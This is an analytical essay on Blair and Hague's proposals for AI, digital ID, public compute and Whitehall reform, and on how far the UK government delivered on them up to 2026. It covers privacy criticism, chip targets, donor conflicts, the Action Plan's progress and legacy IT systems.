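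It does bear on the phrase "paper thin", however. Dunlop and Rutter described a scheme involving three departments, with no clear answer on which would run it or pay for it in the long term. They also doubted that linking people's data would improve services as much as better coordination between those services would. Hague has long complained that Whitehall cannot deliver this kind of project, which is a fair reason for voters to be wary of the scheme.

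### Privacy and the reach of the state

The civil-liberties group Big Brother Watch (2023) responded to the first joint report on the day it was published, agreeing that Britain should lead in technology but accusing Blair and Hague of reviving a "database state". *Blair and Hague's 'digital ID' scheme will leave us all vulnerable*, a column in The Independent, described the scheme as putting every agency's records in "one gigantic database". That is wrong about the identity proposal, which was decentralised, but a fairer description of the single health system proposed in the same report.

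Security was the most concrete worry in the Lords debate of October 2025. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the government's scheme a "honeypot for hackers" and said that One Login had met only about 21 of the 39 outcomes in an official cyber-security assessment. Vallance replied that the scheme would be federated, with no single store of data, and that One Login's problems dated from 2023 and had been resolved. His reply did not address Clement-Jones's claim that the system was still not fully compliant in late 2024 and early 2025.

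Zero-knowledge proofs work well when a citizen chooses to prove something to somebody else. They do not help with the child benefit example, because HMRC has to read the birth record before the parents have done anything, and the parents do not control that. Blair and Hague promised citizens both control over their data and a government that meets needs before people apply, and these promises are in tension. One solution would be to ask parents for permission when they register the birth, though this would add another question to a form.

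Enforcement also creates records. Vallance told peers that the Home Office could see which employers were carrying out checks, and so notice a firm that had many workers but had made only two or three checks. That would help inspectors, but it requires a central log of the checks.

Critics fear what later governments would do with such logs. Britain abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952, after criticism that the authorities were using them for general purposes such as law enforcement. In March 2026 an opposition peer cited a recent dispute over the driving-licence agency's database of images, and asked for the state to be "constitutionally prohibited" from making digital ID compulsory (Hansard). Harford (2025), in *In defence of digital ID*, answered the general fear by saying that an oppressive government has many other tools, and that nobody proposes to abolish the telephone because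 the Gestapo found it useful. He argued that the best protection is a liberal state that works.

Harford is right about dictatorships, but the peer was worried about ordinary governments repeatedly finding convenient new uses for digital ID. A law listing the permitted uses would be a simple answer, and supporters of digital ID should have little reason to object if they mean what they say about its purpose. The question still matters now that the scheme has ended because, as Liberty's *Digital ID* (2026) pointed out, many of the scheme's aims continue through online visas and other identity programmes.

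### Where 30,000 chips came from

In early 2023 Britain had 1.3 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. A government review that March proposed 3,000 AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train and run models, for a national AI Research Resource. It also proposed an exascale supercomputer by 2026, meaning one that can do a billion billion calculations a second. Three months later Blair and Hague asked for 30,000 chips and for exascale capacity within a year, renting it if necessary.

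The larger number, 30,000, comes from their estimate that 3,000 chips was a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train a single model. They also calculated that exascale capacity in 2026 would let the entire British state train about one model of GPT-4's size, four years after OpenAI, and only if nobody needed the machine for anything else.

Blair and Hague estimated that the computing power behind leading models was doubling roughly every six months. At that rate it doubles eight times in four years, so a British machine that matched the frontier in 2022 would have had about 1/256 of the frontier's power by 2026. The tenfold increase in chips would have equalled a little over three doublings, or only about 20 months of growth. Blair and Hague did ask for regular reviews of the total, which suggests they knew that the figure of 30,000 chips suited only 2023.

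Britain exceeded the smaller target but missed the larger one. Isambard-AI, the main machine in the AI Research Resource, opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each more powerful than those that trained GPT-4. Labour shelved the exascale machine, planned for Edinburgh, in August 2024 and restored it in June 2025 with up to £750 million. The delay left no chance of meeting the one-year target and very little chance of meeting the official one. The government has since adopted a goal of expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, on the advice of the AI Opportunities Action Plan.

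Blair and Hague also wanted researchers who asked for more public compute to face more outside scrutiny and to show that they were using it responsibly. They wanted commercial compute providers to check the identity of their largest AI customers, much as banks do.

### Suppliers, donors and sovereign AI

Much of this programme would involve large contracts with technology companies, and Larry Ellison, co-founder of one such company, Oracle, pays for much of the Tony Blair Institute's work. He has given or pledged it hundreds of millions of dollars through his foundation since 2021. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing, and since 2022 it has owned Cerner, which supplies electronic records to NHS hospitals. In February 2025 Ellison told Blair on stage in Dubai that governments should bring all their data together for AI to use. Spiked's *Labour's rush to digital ID reveals the idiocy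 of the technocrats* (2025), a hostile opinion piece, put the institute's turnover at $161 million and complained that it had repeatedly used its resources to argue for mandatory digital ID.

The money cannot explain Blair's support for identity cards, which he was promoting in office 20 years ago. Some of the recommendations also do not suit a company like Oracle. The February 2023 report recommended that government provide digital ID itself and buy AI from British firms at first. The conflict of interest is most serious over the single health system, because a company that already supplies hospital records could hope to win a very large contract. The recommendation may still be right, but ministers should get an independent estimate of its costs and benefits before acting on it.

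Blair and Hague also thought general-purpose AI would soon support so much of the economy that relying entirely on foreign suppliers would threaten national security. They therefore called for sovereign AI, meaning systems and computing power that Britain controls. A consortium of British companies would supply the first systems for public services, while a new public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind would build up the state's own expertise. They warned in February 2023 that there might "only be a few months" in which policy could help Britain catch up.

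No such laboratory followed. The June 2025 spending review instead provided up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, whose main job is to back British AI companies. In a later speech at the defence think tank RUSI, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called for a "decisive shift" towards British investment and greater sovereignty in AI. This approach is mostly industrial policy, and a successful British AI company would not by itself give a hospital or a benefits office a model that the state controls.

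A national model could cost a great deal and still be worse than the best American ones, which would leave patients and claimants with poorer services. In the June 2023 report, Blair and Hague proposed a cheaper alternative, although they meant it for researchers. They wanted public funding for an open multilingual model, and noted that someone had trained an open-source equivalent of Meta's LLaMA for £1.5 million. A government could use the best foreign models every day and keep an open one running on its own machines in case a supplier raised its prices or withdrew.

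Even that would leave Britain dependent on foreign technology. Isambard-AI runs on Nvidia's chips, and a digital wallet runs on phones that use Apple's or Google's software. Blair and Hague accepted that importing ever more advanced chips "may not be wise", and asked for an outside review, within six months, of what a 20-year semiconductor strategy would cost.

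## Turning plans into action: Hague's demands since 2025

By January 2025 Britain had an AI strategy that Hague liked. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who advised Downing Street, had drawn up the AI Opportunities Action Plan, with 50 actions for government, and Keir Starmer had endorsed it in full. Blair and Hague (2025) gave Starmer credit for this in *The New AI Action Plan Offers the UK a Way*, an article for The Times on 12 January. They recognised many of their own ideas in the plan, including more public computing power and new public data sets. They also thought that a general election and tight budgets had slowed progress over the previous year.

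Their worry was what would happen next. Both men knew from their time in office how easily good strategies "get mangled in the machinery of Whitehall", while departments put off decisions and prime ministers pull levers to no effect. To avoid this, they asked for:

- significant extra investment
- fast funding for projects, without the Treasury business cases that they considered poorly suited to technology
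- above all, sustained interest and political capital from the prime minister, who would have to back the plan whenever another department's priorities cut across it.

In 2023 Blair and Hague wanted new agencies, a national laboratory and a new kind of minister. The article mentioned none of these. It called for the prime minister to push one plan through a largely unchanged Whitehall, which is more realistic and easier to check afterwards. But a prime minister can do this for only a few priorities at a time, and the article did not discuss which others Starmer should give up.

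### The Policy Exchange report

Five months later Hague was asking for something much bigger. On 9 June 2025 the think tank Policy Exchange published a report by Ed de Minckwitz, a former senior adviser in Downing Street, with a foreword by Hague. City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* quoted Hague as saying that people like him had "won the argument that AI must be embraced", and that the harder task was "reimagining the very structures of government". He had already called for "a fundamental remodelling of the state" in Citi's *Lord Hague on AI and Government Policy* (2023), a video interview for the bank.

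The foreword commits Hague to that general direction. The detailed proposals are de Minckwitz's. De Minckwitz (2025), in *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, warned that "incrementalism is no longer enough", because existing institutions do not suit the speed and scale of the technology. (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human.) According to City AM, he proposed:

- an Office for Superintelligence, which would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared government is
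- an AI minister in every department, who would sit together on a "superintelligence council" and produce rolling five-year and ten-year plans
- compulsory AI training for senior officials, with separate programmes for people who want a career in advanced technology.

The model for the new office was the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent watchdog that publishes forecasts of tax, spending and debt. It has influence because anyone can compare its figures with the chancellor's promises. An Office for Superintelligence would have no such figures to start from, since there is no agreed measure of whether a ministry is ready for AI. It could still ask all departments which of their tasks a current AI model could do, or how they would cope if a supplier withdrew, and publish the answers. This would fill a gap, because the AI Security Institute tests AI models rather than ministries.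 *The Scaling State*, an October 2026 report by the think tank Re:State, proposed a similar body, an independent Office for Technology Assessment.

The case for an AI minister in every department is weaker. These ministers would come from Parliament, and Blair and Hague said in 2023 that very few of its members knew enough science or engineering. Their council would also produce more plans, although Hague complained in January that Whitehall was failing to carry out the ones it had. Compulsory training is less ambitious but probably better value, because suppliers would find it harder to mislead officials who have used the models.

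Kanishka Narayan, a Labour MP, was among those who endorsed the report. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reported that Burnham later made him minister for AI with the right to attend cabinet. His appointment puts an AI minister in cabinet meetings, though not in every department. Narayan has promised regulation to deal with "material risks" to jobs and national security, and says the government rejects "tech boosterism".

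### Hague's speeches and the later joint reports

In a lecture at Oxford on 28 April 2025, Hague called AI "the greatest ever challenge for the modern state", as Lofthouse (2025) reported in *Hague Speaks on Global Security*. He argued that the state must sponsor technology rather than leave it to the free market, particularly in security and defence. This was a shift from the speech that made him famous at 16, when he called for tax cuts and a smaller state at the Conservative conference.

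The Oxford Blue's *Lord Hague on Trump, AI and UK Politics* reported a talk to students in January 2026, in which Hague criticised Starmer's record on technology. He wanted the government to invest more and move faster on AI, robotics and biotech, and warned that Britain would otherwise come to depend on China and depend even more on the United States. He was friendlier in an interview after the talk, where Cherwell's *Hague speaks at Oxford Politics Society* (2026) quoted him as saying that ministers were "doing some welcome things". He said he was in regular contact with two of them, Liz Kendall and Patrick Vallance. Hague seems to approve of the government's direction but want more money and speed. He is also chancellor of Oxford, which would gain from higher spending on science, and he praised Vallance for supporting the growth corridor between Oxford and Cambridge.

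According to Lib Dem Voice's *AI and Liberal Democracy*, Hague also wrote in The Times that the key new phrase in politics was "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that design their own successors, and that politics had to catch up. The post's author agreed that politics had to catch up but objected that some Liberal Democrats had already started. If Hague is right about the technology, slow approval becomes a bigger problem, because several generations of AI could come and go while a department spends two years approving a system.

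The two most recent joint reports extend the argument to biosecurity and quantum technology. The biosecurity report on William Hague's website opens by claiming that the technological revolution creates new challenges for security and "technological sovereignty". The quantum report describes the revolution as a series of waves and argues that Britain must catch up in AI and lead in quantum technology, which uses the behaviour of very small particles for computing and other purposes.

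Each new field strengthens the case for changing Whitehall's normal rules, since government can hardly set up a Vaccine Taskforce for every important technology. It also makes it harder to meet Hague's January 2025 demand for sustained personal backing from the prime minister, who would have little time for anything else after giving that backing to AI, biotech, robotics, biosecurity and quantum technology.

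### Thirty-eight actions out of fifty

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress update published in January, said the government had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions in a year. The Institute for Government concluded in a 2026 assessment that "the bold rhetoric of the past year has not been delivered on", and that the changes so far were nowhere near enough to transform the state.

Both can be true because they measure different things. DSIT counted commitments, and many of the achievements it described were launches, designations or sums of money. It had designated five AI Growth Zones, where data centres get help with planning permission and power, but admitted that it still had to bring them "from designation to delivery". The Health Data Research Service had up to £600 million from government and the Wellcome charity, and a chief executive who had started only weeks earlier.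 Some results had reached the public, though. AI was helping to read a third of the NHS's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans.

The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* found that the civil service had grown by 1 per cent in a year, to 520,440 people, although ministers wanted it smaller. The government first promised a workforce plan, setting out the staff and skills it would need, for summer 2025, then postponed it to the end of that year and again to the first half of 2026. In later advice to the new head of the civil service, the institute noted that the plan was still missing and that barriers still stopped policy officials and digital specialists from working together. More encouragingly, the number of digital and data staff grew by 13.5 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

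A ministry can designate a zone or open a fund with its existing staff and rules. Connecting a data centre to the grid is harder because it needs the agreement of people with other goals. The Spectator Australia quoted a frustrated official on the competition between AI and clean energy. The energy secretary had a 2030 target and a limited number of grid connections, and did not want to put a data centre ahead of a wind farm. Forcing the secretary to do so would have upset Labour MPs who were already threatening to remove Starmer. The government admits that some data-centre projects face waits of fifteen years for a connection, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026).

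Blair and Hague had foreseen this kind of conflict when they asked the prime minister to back the plan against other departments. But the energy secretary was defending another of the government's promises, not acting out of slowness or ignorance. The government would have had to choose between that promise and the plan however Whitehall was reformed.

Starmer's government provided a good deal of money, including £2 billion for computing power. There is less sign of progress on funding rules. In October 2026 Re:State still listed funding among the systems not designed for AI. It cited DSIT's 2025 survey, in which only one in five respondents thought the funding model allowed effective investment in digital services.

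The best evidence on the prime minister's backing comes from Starmer's technology secretary. Kendall (2026) wrote in *Prepare or decline* on 30 November that Britain would succeed only if AI was a top priority for government, and added, "This has not been the case so far." She was lobbying for a bigger place for AI in Burnham's ten-year plan, so she had a reason to stress the neglect, but she was also criticising a period when she had been technology secretary herself.

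The count of 38 is therefore some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Hague's warning. In the plan's first year, Whitehall carried out the parts that one department could do by itself, but got stuck where several had to agree.

### Civil service reform under Starmer and Burnham

In January 2026 Darren Jones, the minister in charge of reforming the state, announced that Starmer wanted a "complete rewiring of the state". In his speech, *Move fast fix things* (2026), Jones acknowledged that ministers in his position had promised this before and that the public had not believed them.

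A month later Starmer sacked Chris Wormald, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior official, and replaced him with Antonia Romeo. According to *Civil Service Reform 28*, part of an online history of Whitehall, the press had reported that Starmer's team had "buyer's remorse" about Wormald because they thought him too attached to the status quo. The reason for his dismissal never became entirely clear.

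Romeo began with modest steps. In May 2026 she invited nominations for an AI innovation award, promising winners vouchers, a signed certificate and a chance to present their work to ministers (Romeo, 2026). In June she confirmed that she was leading a review of the civil service's organisation, performance and transformation (Civil Service World, *Cab sec review of civil service set to report findings in early 2027*, 2026). In early November she added AI adoption, a simpler state and devolution to her published objectives.

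She made the larger argument in a lecture on 10 November, with Burnham in the audience. Romeo (2026), in *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, said the civil service of tomorrow "must look very different". She recalled her second day as an official in 2000, when the facilities team discovered they had mistaken her grade, took away her six chairs with arms and brought four without. Nobody had meant the rules to produce this, she said. She also traced the generalist official back to the Northcote–Trevelyan report of 1854, the founding document of the modern civil service. In 2023, Blair and Hague had blamed this generalist tradition, which Romeo is trying to change, for Whitehall's lack of technical knowledge.

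Outside observers want results. On the eve of the lecture, Hill (2026) wrote in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall* that the civil service was weary after years of "over-promised and under-delivered reforms". The Institute for Government also published *Antonia Romeo now needs reforms to match her rhetoric*. Romeo's review is not due until early 2027, so it is too soon to say whether she will do better than her predecessors.

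On his first full day in office, Burnham changed how government works, as Johnstone reported in *New UK prime minister unveils plan to 'rewire government'*. A policy paper followed, with measures meant to make the civil service "smaller and more strategic", according to Dunton (2026), in *Moves between central government and wider public sector ‘will become the norm’*. Blair and Hague's 2023 plan for a "strategic state" used similar language, but they wanted more power beside the prime minister, while Burnham wants to pass decisions out of Westminster. Romeo expects officials to move regularly between central government and the wider public sector as a result. Devolution may free a mayor or a council to try new tools, but it could also leave more separate bodies buying their own systems, which is already a problem in the NHS.

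AI was not an obvious priority for Burnham at first. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, reported that he had needed persuading to have a cabinet minister for it. As with vaccines in 2020, it took an emergency to get the prime minister's full attention. Burnham then confirmed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that had probably used AI tools. He proposed a rapid review of defences in every department and set out four principles, including human control, but did not commit to a new law.

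Blair and Hague had asked for that attention to be sustained. In the 23 months after their article, Britain changed its prime minister and its cabinet secretary and abolished the department in charge of the AI plan. Hague usually criticises the machinery of government, but the politicians running it made all of these changes and were at least as much of an obstacle.

### Old computer systems

Alex Case, a former senior official in Number 10 and the Cabinet Office, puts more of the blame on technology. In *Believe me, modernising the civil service is easier said than done*, Case (2026) argued that one of Romeo's main challenges is legacy systems, which departments have customised heavily and documented badly. His team once needed to know how border controls affected animals and food products. The environment department should have had the data, since every pen of hens is on a register, but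 its systems made the information slow to extract and hard to check. Officials across government still copy figures into spreadsheets by hand, and often make mistakes.

If old systems are the main obstacle, much of Hague's programme does not address the problem. Appointing a minister for AI will not make an unsearchable database searchable, and an AI tool that works from mistyped figures will produce wrong answers faster.

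But old computer systems do not explain some of the clearest setbacks. The data centres were waiting for electricity. The Spectator Australia reported that the government recommended AI transcription tools to save doctors paperwork, but NHS England then told GPs not to use them because it wanted more testing. NHS England may well have been right, but new computers would not have settled the disagreement. AI also spread to a third of chest X-rays despite the NHS's fragmented records.

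The systems are still old largely because of failures in funding, hiring and management, which Hague has complained about since 2023. Case himself described officials who were reluctant to share data, and others who had become attached to systems that only they understood. He also blamed long supplier contracts, a shortage of AI skills and unclear responsibility. Re:State added that government treats digital work as a collection of individual projects. A department that gets money to launch a system, but little to maintain it, will have an old system in ten years. The old technology then makes every later reform slower and more expensive.

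Case is hopeful AI can rebuild old systems from their manuals, training videos and outdated code, with less time, cost and risk than a conventional replacement. If so, the technical problem should shrink over the next few years. But someone in each department will still have to find the money, decide which systems to keep, and persuade the people protecting the old ones to give them up.
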